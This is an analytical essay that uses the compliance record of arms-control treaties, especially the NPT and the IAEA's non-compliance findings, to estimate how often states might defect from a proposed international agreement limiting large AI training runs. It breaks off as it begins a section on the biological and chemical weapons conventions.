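# Past compliance with arms control and technology treaties as a guide to defection from an AI agreement

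## What a defection rate measures and why it matters for an AI agreement

Since the 1960s, governments have signed treaties that limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and trade in the technology behind them. Some parties have cheated in secret, some have broken the treaties openly, and some have given notice and left. This record is the closest thing to evidence on how much an agreement to limit the training of dangerous AI systems would reduce risk, given that some states might cheat.

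No such agreement is in force, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a detailed draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps in a run) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. States would have to move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities, and would restrict research that makes training cheaper. Scher and colleagues name two threats to the scheme: countries that stay outside it, and secret state-backed projects in countries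 that have joined. A defection rate is relevant only to the second, because countries outside the agreement have made no commitment to break.

Defection here means that a party's government does what the agreement bans, secretly or openly, or leaves the agreement to do it. The risk an agreement removes is the probability of catastrophe without it minus the probability with it. The more likely it is that some party defects and succeeds, the less risk the agreement removes. If a successful defection were certain, the agreement would mostly change who builds the dangerous system and when. If a government starts a secret training run and inspectors seize its chips in the third month, it has defected but restored little of the risk the agreement removed.

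There is no history of AI treaties, so anyone estimating the chance of defection has to use the history of other treaties. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. The estimator has to choose that class, which could be every party to every weapons treaty or only great powers that made promises to their rivals. The base rate supplies a prior, which is the probability (or range of probabilities) that the estimator assigns before weighing evidence about the particular case, such as the quality of the inspections or how badly a government wants what the treaty bans. Two careful people can agree on every historical fact and still arrive at priors that differ by a factor of twenty-five, because they count different events as defections and divide by different sets of cases.

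### What counts as a failure

Take the top first. Agreements fail in at least four ways, and the other parties do not lose the same amount each time.

A technical violation breaches a binding duty without bringing the state any closer to what the treaty bans. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its parties to consider before each export whether criminals might end up with the weapons, and also to file a yearly report. Only 46 of its 118 parties, about 40%, filed their 2025 report on time, according to the treaty's monitors in Blick's *Inquiète, la Suisse observe l'opacité des ventes d'armes*. Counting late filing as cheating would put the violation rate near 60% in a single year, but that rate would not show who sold arms to whom. Some technical violations are more serious than late paperwork. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a review of American findings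 since 1984 by the State Department official then in charge of arms control, recalls that in 1990 the United States found the Soviet Union in violation of the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests because Soviet tests had vented radioactive material into the air.

When people speak of cheating, they usually mean a covert programme. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Ford, Russia probably started secret work on such a missile by the mid-2000s and first flew it in 2008. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and declared a violation in 2014. The detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by others, may therefore have been as long as about eight years, though what American intelligence knew before 2013 is not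 public.

Withdrawal is lawful when a party uses the exit clause and gives notice, but it still ends the restraint. Whether it amounts to defection depends on what the party leaves to do. North Korea announced its departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 and went on to build an arsenal, which is a clear case of defection. The American exit from the INF Treaty in 2019 is harder to classify. The United States left because Russia had refused to give up its missile, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* points out that only 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States test-launched a missile that the treaty would have banned. The MIRI draft allows withdrawal with 12 months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary*, and during that year the other parties may act to ensure that the departing party does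 not keep the means to build what the agreement bans.

Leakage occurs when banned goods or work get through by way of firms or individuals, without any government deciding to defect. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that in 2021 the United States sanctioned three entities in China for supplying Iran, North Korea and Syria with goods and technology that could help them build nuclear-capable missiles. In such cases it is hard to tell a firm's act from a state's. American officials have changed their minds about Russian missile-technology transfers. In 2003 they judged the transfers contrary to the guidelines that Russia had accepted, in 2005 they judged that similar transfers were "not directly precluded", and in 2010 they saw no sign that Russia had acted inconsistently with its commitments. Under an AI agreement, it would also be hard to tell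 whether a firm or a state was responsible for smuggled chips.

Real cases can move from one of these categories to another. In 2007 Russia announced that it was "suspending" the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. In the American view, the treaty gave no legal basis for this, and the United States classed Russia as non-compliant from then on. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023. An analyst could date the defection to 2007 and call it an open violation, or date it to 2023 and call it a withdrawal.

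### One invented treaty, four rates

The bottom of the fraction makes more difference still. Imagine a treaty with 100 parties that has been in force for 20 years. Four of the parties are capable, meaning that each could do the banned thing on its own at a dangerous scale. Two parties have violated the treaty, and both were among the capable four. A party-year is one party bound for one year, so the treaty has run up 2,000 of them, 80 by capable parties. Counting each violation once, the record can yield any of these figures:

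| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 2 of 100 | 2% over 20 years |
| Capable parties | 2 of 4 | 50% over 20 years |
| Party-years | 2 of 2,000 | 0.1% a year |
| Capable party-years | 2 of 80 | 2.5% a year |

None of these is a mistake. A diplomat could truthfully say that 98% of the parties had complied, and a sceptic that half of the parties that mattered had not. For an AI agreement the sceptic's denominator seems more appropriate, at least at the start, because most frontier AI development is centred in the United States and China, according to Scher and colleagues. Compliance by states that could not train a frontier model anyway is weak evidence of how those two would behave.

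Counting only capable parties gives a more relevant defection rate, but the sample is tiny. With two violators out of four, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to about 93%, and one more violator would raise the observed rate by 25 percentage points. Counting all parties gives a steadier rate, but it doesn't measure how often capable parties defect.

Counting each violation once is also a choice. Suppose that each of the two violators cheated for ten years. Counting every year spent in violation gives a rate of 20 in 2,000, or 1%, which is ten times the figure in the table. That rate correctly measures how much of the time parties were cheating, but it overstates how likely a party is to start. It is easy to count repeated violations by mistake when using official sources, because American reports repeat a finding every year until the matter ends. Russia's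 one banned missile, for example, appears in all seven editions from 2014 to 2020.

### From an annual rate to a chance over decades

An AI agreement might have to last a long time. Scher and colleagues speak of a halt of "potentially decades". To turn an annual rate r into a chance over T years, start from the chance that nothing happens. In any one year that is 1 − r. If the rate stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of T clean years in a row is (1 − r)^T, and the chance of at least one defection is what remains:

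1 − (1 − r)^T

At the all-party rate of 0.1% a year, a party has about a 2% chance of defecting over 20 years. At the capable-party rate of 2.5%, the chance is 22% over 10 years, 40% over 20 and 64% over 40.

The 40% is lower than the half of capable parties that defected within twenty years in the invented treaty because the 80 capable party-years include years in which a party was already cheating and so could not start. If both violators began cheating at the midpoint, only 60 party-years were at risk, the annual rate is 3.3%, and the formula gives 49%. This correction hardly matters when rates are small, but it does matter when there are few parties and rates are high.

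The same formula gives the chance that at least one of several parties defects if we count party-years instead of years. Four capable parties over 20 years make 80 party-years, so at a defection rate of 2.5% per party-year, the chance that at least one defects is 87%. For superintelligence, this is arguably the probability that matters most, because Scher and colleagues hold that any actor who built it, anywhere, would threaten everyone.

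All of this assumes a constant defection rate, which the record gives reasons to doubt. Ford argues that Moscow's compliance has varied with political conditions. It was poor in the early 1980s, improved as the Cold War ended, and worsened again from the mid-2000s. He was a serving official making a case against Russia, but his dates for particular breaches and repairs mostly support this pattern. Compliance also varied by treaty. American reports found Russia in compliance with the agreements on long-range nuclear arms even in the bad years up to 2020. That later changed, and in 2023 Washington adopted countermeasures against what it called Russian violations of New START, the last of those agreements.

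If the defection rate varies from year to year, the cumulative risk can still be estimated from its average. Ten calm years at 1% a year and ten tense years at 5% give a 46% chance of defection over the twenty years, almost the same as a steady 3%. But someone who measured only the calm years and assumed 1% throughout would predict 18%.

One party's defection can also prompt another's. Iran began to breach its 2015 nuclear deal in 2019, a year after the United States left it (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). The United States suspended its obligations under the conventional forces treaty a month after Russia's withdrawal in 2023. When defections cluster like this, a calculation that treats the parties as independent overstates the chance of at least one defection and understates the chance that the whole agreement collapses.

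AI adds a reason for the defection rate to rise over time that has no close match in the older treaties. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that pace it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so what took 10^24 FLOP on the day of signature would take 10^22, the threshold below which the draft requires no reporting. Cheating would become easier to do and to hide, and more parties would become capable of it, so both the rate and the number of parties it applies to would rise. The draft tries to counter this with research restrictions and a power to revise the thresholds, and how constant the rate stayed would depend on how well these worked. Scher and colleagues concede that a single large advance could come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer architecture,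 which current language models use, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

### Who decides that a breach occurred

Every rate above depends on knowing who the violators are. For some treaties, a standing body checks compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the nuclear material of NPT members that have no nuclear weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the destruction of the American chemical stockpile. Such bodies can detect only what their mandate and instruments allow. The organisation behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but it cannot use the treaty's further means of investigating small explosions until the treaty enters into force. The treaty is not in force because states including the United States and China have not ratified it.

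The US State Department's annual compliance report to Congress is the source that covers most of these treaties together. American officials have produced such reports since 1984, at first only about the Soviet Union. The statute, which PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* reproduces, requires the Secretary of State to submit the report by 15 April, with the agreement of the head of US intelligence and after consulting the Defense and Energy Departments and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The report must identify every open question about other countries' compliance and must keep discussing each significant issue raised since 1995 until it is resolved. It must be unclassified as far as practicable, but the supporting intelligence may go into classified annexes.

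The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the latest edition to define its terms in full, distinguishes violations from compliance concerns, and any count of defections depends on that distinction. A violation is an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's binding obligations. A compliance concern is a case in which the government has reason to suspect a breach but is too uncertain about the facts or the law to make a determination. (For political commitments that are not legally binding, officials speak of "adherence" instead.) The 2025 edition lists North Korea as in violation of the NPT when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, but it contains no finding that Burma committed a violation in 2024, although Washington is still uneasy about Burma's past nuclear work.

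The case of Chinese nuclear testing shows how the line works in practice. In 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" but did not conclude that China had violated the CTBT, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. A year later the department wrote that the United States could not rule out such activities. The 2021 edition did not repeat the 2019 allegation, and the April 2025 edition did not mention Chinese tests, as The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020.

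The public evidence for that charge is thin. On the day of the accusation, the head of the test-ban organisation replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, 2026). He later added that the stations had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart, far below the yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT that the network can reliably detect, and that he could not establish their cause from this data alone. Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, called the event a "probable explosion" based on data from a station in Kazakhstan (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Norway's seismological foundation could neither confirm nor refute the claim. China denies it and says that Washington wants a pretext to resume its own tests. Within seven years,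 a capable party has thus been suspected, omitted and accused of a violation. In the invented treaty, if one of the two violators were such a case, the capable-party rate would be either 25% or 50%, depending on the edition.

Critics of the American reports attribute these problems to having one government act as judge. The Federation of American Scientists complained that the 2020 edition offered little evidence for some of its gravest charges. For example, officials asserted that Russia had run experiments with a nuclear yield, but wrote that they did not know how many, "if any", had taken place in 2019, and left the rest to a classified annex. The Federation also thought that the Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties. Washington does not apply the same suspicion to itself, and the 2025 edition, like earlier ones, finds the United States in compliance with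 all its obligations. Russia's foreign ministry, which is not a neutral reader, dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise". From the other side, the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* faulted the State Department for leaving out suspected Russian and Chinese low-yield tests and for being too quick to tolerate violations.

I̶t̶ The record is still usable, since some of the largest findings have support from people with no reason to flatter Washington.

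The Federation itself believed that Russia had probably broken the INF Treaty. In the late 1980s the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Americans had complained about for years was "a clear violation" of the treaty limiting missile defences. But there has been at least one false alarm. Reports in 1984, 1985 and 1988 raised suspicions that Soviet underground tests violated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped them at 150 kilotons, but Ford writes that joint US-Soviet experiments then showed that the Soviets had not been cheating. An estimator can count only violations for a low figure and add compliance concerns for a high one, though both counts miss undetected cheating.

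An AI agreement on MIRI's model would probably have the same difficulty. Its Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would settle disputes and confirm violations, and it would act by unanimous consensus. If that rule applied to findings of violation, neither country could be found in violation without its own vote. The draft also commits both countries to verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services, and in a serious dispute everyone else would likely have only one government's accusation and the other's denial.

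## Nuclear nonproliferation: who cheated, and how often

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a good place to start counting violations because an international body judges whether most of its members comply. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. More than 190 states have joined it, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

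The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. Every other party promises never to acquire any and, under Article III, lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In exchange, the non-nuclear parties get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that all parties will "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarmament (quoted in The Loop's *Nuclear future*). Any party may leave on three months' notice.

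The treaty makes inspections mandatory only for parties without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed parties accept them voluntarily, and no body rules on whether they are honouring Article VI. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites figures from Stockholm peace researchers showing that the world's nuclear-armed states had more warheads deployed at the end of 2025 than at the start. A government without nuclear weapons could fairly call that bad faith, but nobody keeps an official count of such breaches. The United States and China, which would lead the coalition in MIRI's draft AI agreement, are both among the five, so the rates below do not show how either behaves when inspectors can demand access.

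### What the inspectors look for

Each non-nuclear party to the NPT concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration against operators' records, camera footage and samples. If a discrepancy involves a "significant quantity" of material, it is classed as an "anomaly" and reported to the agency's head. A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb, either 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The state gets a chance to explain before anyone accuses it. This account comes from *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, by Olli Heinonen, who used to run the IAEA's safeguards department.

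Until the early 1990s, inspectors mostly checked that declared material was where the state said it was. They did much less to find out whether the state had declared everything. Iraq had signed a safeguards agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War the victors found that it had a full weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. According to CSIS, arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a first test.

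Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material too. The agency began a reform called Program 93+2, and in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that conclude an Additional Protocol must give the IAEA information about their whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mining to waste, and about research that involves no nuclear material. They must also let inspectors into more places. CSIS counted 133 countries that had concluded a protocol.

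None of the eight states whose breaches reached the IAEA Board of Governors up to 2020 had an Additional Protocol in force when it committed them. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the protocol works, because it is voluntary and a government with something to hide can decline it. Heinonen points out that finding a secret plant usually takes intelligence capabilities the IAEA does not have.

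When IAEA inspectors suspect a breach, they report to the Director General, who passes the matter to the Board, a body of 35 member states that can decide by vote. Under the agency's statute, the Board must report any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, though in practice it has used some discretion. "Non-compliance" has no accepted definition, which Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds surprising given what depends on it. He reads it as a material breach, one that affects the purpose of the agreement. The Board may act without proof that anyone was building a bomb if inspectors cannot rule out that a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Carlson takes the usual standard to be the balance of probabilities.

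A state can be in non-compliance because it denied inspectors access to a site. The IAEA rules only on whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement. It leaves the Security Council and the other parties to the NPT to decide whether the state has broken the treaty itself.

### The findings

The IAEA Board of Governors has made seven findings of noncompliance against six states. Governments hide weapons programmes, so in several of these cases the public record shows only that the work had begun by a certain date.

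| State | What it did | Under way by | How it came to light | Board finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret weapons programme | 1991 at the latest | Defeat in the Gulf War, then inspections | July 1991 |
| Romania | Unreported laboratory work on extracting plutonium from spent fuel | December 1985 | A new government reported it in May 1992 | June 1992 |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium work, refusal of a special inspection | 1992 at the latest | Inspectors noticed inconsistencies in 1992 | April 1993 |
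| Libya | Secret uranium enrichment for weapons | About 1993 at the latest | Libya disclosed it in December 2003 | March 2004 |
| Iran | Undeclared nuclear material and facilities | 2002 at the latest | Public reports in 2002 | September 2005 |
| Syria | Undeclared reactor | September 2007 at the latest | Israel bombed the site; the IAEA received information in 2008 | June 2011 |
| Iran | Failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | 2019 | IAEA investigation | June 2025 |

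Sources differ on the cases and dates in even this short list. Carlson dates Iran's first finding to 2006, when the Board sent the case to the Security Council, but the Board adopted the resolution that uses the word "non-compliance" in September 2005. Heinonen counts only four states that the Board judged non-compliant up to 2020, leaving out Romania and Libya because the Board reported them to the Security Council "for information purposes" only. Carlson includes both, and the Board did declare in its Libya resolution that the country's failures "constituted non-compliance". Romania's case is the weakest, since the Board adopted no resolution and its chair only took note of a report about "non-compliance by the former regime".

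North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not conclude its safeguards agreement until 1992. Inspectors then found that its first declaration did not match their evidence on plutonium. They asked for a special inspection, and when North Korea refused, the Board found it in noncompliance. North Korea's is the only one of the five weapons programmes on the list that the agency's ordinary inspections exposed.

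In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded fuel from a reactor without letting the IAEA carry out its standard checks, which left inspectors unable to tell how much plutonium it might have extracted. Later that year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium reactors in return for new light-water reactors. The freeze delayed its plutonium program, but in October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

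CSIS observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. This is true but makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because North Korea did much of the preparation as a member and then withdrew.

Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after more than a decade of work that relied on the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The Board praised its cooperation when it found Libya in noncompliance. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and inspectors found processed uranium particles there the following June, but the Board took three more years to agree on a finding of noncompliance. Syria then refused for years to discuss other sites. A war ended Iraq's programme and an air strike ended Syria's, so anyone reassured by the small number of successful defections is also relying on other states' willingness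 to use force.

### South Korea and Egypt

Two of Heinonen's eight cases are countries that the Board never formally found in non-compliance, so they help test what such a finding measures.

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had used lasers to produce milligrams of enriched uranium in 2000 without reporting it. South Korea had also failed to report separating some plutonium. It came forward while preparing its first declaration under its new Additional Protocol. The Director General called the matter "of serious concern", but the Board did not refer it to the Security Council. Also in 2004, the agency found inconsistencies in information Egypt had supplied. A February 2005 report criticised "repeated failures by Egypt to report nuclear material and facilities", and by 2008 the agency considered the matter closed.

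South Korea and Romania both did small-scale laboratory work that could have been useful to a weapons programme, kept it from the IAEA, and voluntarily reported it some years later, but only Romania is on the list. One reason may be that Romania's new government was reporting the acts of a dictatorship it had replaced, so a finding did it little harm. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* argues that the South Korean and Egyptian breaches "were effectively cases of non-compliance". Heinonen's study is inconsistent on this point. Its summary of the cases gives dates for a Board "non-compliance conclusion" on both South Korea and Egypt, but its main text describes the Board as expressing concern.

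The formal label is therefore a poor guide to how serious the act was. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* gives a better one, noting that most observers regard five of the eight cases as serious and three as less so. The serious five are presumably Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, the same countries CSIS names as having tried to cheat the treaty by secretly pursuing weapons. The other three would then be violations but not defections in the sense used here, and each was settled with a single report.

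Iran's is the disputed case among the five, because it has always denied wanting a bomb. American intelligence services and the IAEA have long believed that it ran a coordinated weapons programme until 2003 and isolated experiments for several years after, according to TVC News' *International Atomic Energy Agency board says Iran in breach of obligations*.

### Iran since the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. It accepted extra inspections and limits on its enrichment, its centrifuges and its stocks of uranium and heavy water, and it began to apply an Additional Protocol provisionally. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In its statement for that year, the IAEA still concluded that all of Iran's declared nuclear material was in peaceful use. Iran began to exceed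 the limits step by step in 2019, and in January 2020 it announced that it was no longer bound by any of them.

Iran had received sanctions relief in return for its restraint, and the United States left the deal to take that relief back. By the definition used here, the American exit was therefore a defection as well as a withdrawal. Within five years, two of the seven states in the deal had stopped keeping it, and the most powerful was the first to stop. Seven states are too few to estimate a defection rate, but a count of cheating by the inspected side alone would show no defection in 2018, the year the deal began to collapse.

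The IAEA spent years asking Iran to explain uranium traces found at places it had never declared. From June 2020 the Board passed several resolutions urging Iran to answer, but it made no formal finding (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance, the first such decision in almost 20 years (Reuters, *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025)). The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Heinonen had noted in 2020 that every earlier finding had an overwhelming majority, but barely more than half the Board supported this one, and Russia and China voted against it.

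Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month. Another war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the attacks on Iran's facilities had caused what the West called non-compliance. That is a fair description of why inspectors cannot get in today, but the attacks cannot explain the finding of non-compliance, which came the day before the bombing began.

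It is much harder to say what Iran is doing now. Before the 2025 strikes it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site and does not know how much of the rest survived.

The agency wrote in a report of 13 November 2026 that it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This is essentially the test that Carlson describes. Iran replied that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, but affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring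 can't proceed* (2026)). It remains a party to the treaty. A government hiding uranium from bombers would behave much like one hiding it from inspectors, so a careful coder would record the present situation as a known breach of the duty to admit inspectors and an open question about weapons.

The dispute also prevented agreement at the treaty's latest review conference, which about 130 parties attended from 28 April to 22 May 2026. Parties meet about every five years to assess the NPT and agree on a plan. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the final document because the parties could not agree on how to address Iran's programme and the American and Israeli war against it. He later spoke of the "growing attractiveness" of nuclear weapons. This was the third review conference in a row to fail, which is a bad sign for the treaty's politics. But failing to agree is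 not a violation, and no party left the treaty after any of the three. Failed review conferences have so far been a poor predictor of defection.

### The rate, three ways

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 185 parties besides the five nuclear powers. Six of them (3.2%) have been the subject of a formal finding of noncompliance. Counting only the five that had weapons programmes lowers the rate to 2.7%, while adding South Korea and Egypt to the six raises it to 4.3%. These rates are uncertain because there are so few cases. Five out of 185, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%. Only North Korea, or about 0.5% of the parties, left the treaty and built weapons.

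The count of party-years is rougher. If all 185 parties had been bound since 1970, the total would now be about 10,400. Many joined later (Argentina and Brazil only after the Cold War), so the true total is lower. If membership averaged three-quarters of today's level, it is about 7,800. Five programmes in 7,800 to 10,400 party-years is a rate of 0.05% to 0.06% a year, or about a 1% chance that a given party starts one within 20 years.

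The rate has not been constant, with no findings in the treaty's first 21 years and five in the next 14. Romania's experiments date from 1985 and Libya's programme from the early 1990s or before, so part of the lack of early findings is because inspectors were not looking for such activity. Any use of these figures has to correct for this.

The parties most comparable to the capable parties of an AI agreement are those that had explored or pursued nuclear weapons. This is also the least certain denominator for a rate of cheating. There is no definitive list, because governments conceal the evidence and the count depends on whether a feasibility study qualifies or only an actual programme. Suppose that 15 to 25 of the non-nuclear parties belong on such a list.

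| Denominator | Five weapons programmes | Six states with formal findings | All eight reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 185 non-nuclear parties | 2.7% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 7,800 to 10,400 party-years | 0.05–0.06% a year | 0.06–0.08% a year | 0.08–0.10% a year |
| 15 to 25 interested parties (assumed) | 20–33% | 24–40% | 32–53% |

The rate in the last row is about ten times the rate in the first. It is an illustration, since its denominator is assumed, but no plausible list of interested parties would bring the rate near 3%. CSIS says that dozens of states have the money and engineers to build a bomb. If 40 of those were non-nuclear parties and all five programmes were in that group, the rate would be 12.5%. It is doubtful that Libya was in that group, given how much of its programme it had to buy.

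### What Fuhrmann and Lupu found

These rates show what members did, but not what the same states would have done without the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to answer that question in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data from 1970 to 2000 with one observation per country per year.

Comparing treaty members directly with outsiders would be misleading, because a government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by joining. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore first used a statistical model to estimate how willing each country was to join in a given year. They then paired observations from inside and outside the treaty that had similar estimates, and ran a regression on the matched sample. If the model captures what governments wanted, any remaining difference within the pairs should come from membership.

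The difference was large. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a companion to the essay cited above, gives the estimated annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons as 6.65% for countries outside the treaty and 1.14% for those inside. Putting these figures through the formula for cumulative risk gives:

| | Annual chance | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
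| Outside the treaty | 6.65% | 50% | 75% |
| Inside the treaty | 1.14% | 11% | 20% |

That 20% needs checking against the list of cases before a forecaster uses it in a model of an AI agreement. If the treaty had 100 non-nuclear members throughout the period, a low estimate, and each had a 1.14% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, about 35 programmes would have begun by 2000, but the known number is about five.

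There are two likely reasons for the gap. First, the members in a matched sample are those that resemble the outsiders, so they were probably more tempted than the average member. Second, CSIS describes the outcome as whether a country pursued weapons in a given year, so a ten-year programme could count ten times. On that reading, 1.14% means that about one member in 88 was pursuing weapons at any one time, which is much closer to the historical record. Compounding the figure over 20 years would then overstate the chance that a typical party starts to cheat.

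For a party that badly wants what the treaty bans, 20% over 20 years may still be about right. That figure is at the bottom of the range for interested parties in the earlier table, though the match could be a coincidence. The data also end only three years after the Board approved the Additional Protocol, so almost all of them come from a time when inspectors seldom searched for undeclared sites.

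### Why the effect stays disputed

Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 earlier statistical studies of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and proliferation. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The small number of cases explains much of this. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and perhaps a few times as many have ever tried to get them, so studies have little statistical power. The cases are also hard to code, because historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and sometimes about whether they existed. Shifting the dates of one or two programmes by a few years can change a result. CSIS makes this point about the whole literature.

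Self-selection pulls mostly the other way. If peaceful states are more likely to join, a naive study should find that members proliferate less even if the treaty does nothing. A sceptic can reasonably ask why seven studies found no clear benefit when the comparison was probably tilted in the treaty's favour. The best reply is that studies this weak would often miss a real effect. I think that reply is 

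adequate for the older studies, but it does not show that the effect exists.

Matching reduces the selection problem without removing it. CSIS imagines three types of member. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, then found that inspections made the weapons too dangerous to pursue. In the third type, one government ratified the treaty and a more ambitious successor regretted it. The treaty restrains only the last two types, but all three have reason to claim that they belong to the first. No data set can sort them reliably, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's model omits any motive that governments hid from researchers. Their tests suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result, but a much smaller one could still shrink the gap between 6.65% and 1.14%.

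The historical arguments don't settle whether the treaty itself restrains states either. Pessimists such as the political scientist Richard Betts argue that the treaty results from restraint rather than causing it, and that it is a "scrap of paper" when a state's security is at stake. Optimists reply that inspections deter cheating by making it more likely that others will notice and respond, and that membership strengthens domestic groups, such as the operators of power reactors, that would lose from a breach. In 1963 President Kennedy saw the possibility of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, and there are still only nine. But nobody can count the governments that inspections deterred, because they leave no trace. CSIS concludes that the treaty has a real effect whose size is hard to establish, which seems about right.

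This dispute matters much less for estimating how often states would defect from an AI agreement than for estimating how much risk a treaty removes. The defection rate among NPT members describes what states did after signing, whether the treaty restrained them or they would have held back anyway. But if selection explained the whole gap between members and outsiders, the NPT would have prevented nothing, despite its low defection rate. Newer data are unlikely to resolve the dispute because almost no states remain outside the treaty to compare with members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

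## Biological and chemical weapons: two bans, one without inspectors

The bans on biological and chemical weapons allow a comparison that the NPT alone does not, because nearly every government has joined both and only the chemical ban has inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1997. Each forbids a whole class of weapon to every party, with no exception like the NPT's for five nuclear powers. The chemical convention's standing inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. If inspection makes governments comply, the same governments should have complied better with the chemical ban.

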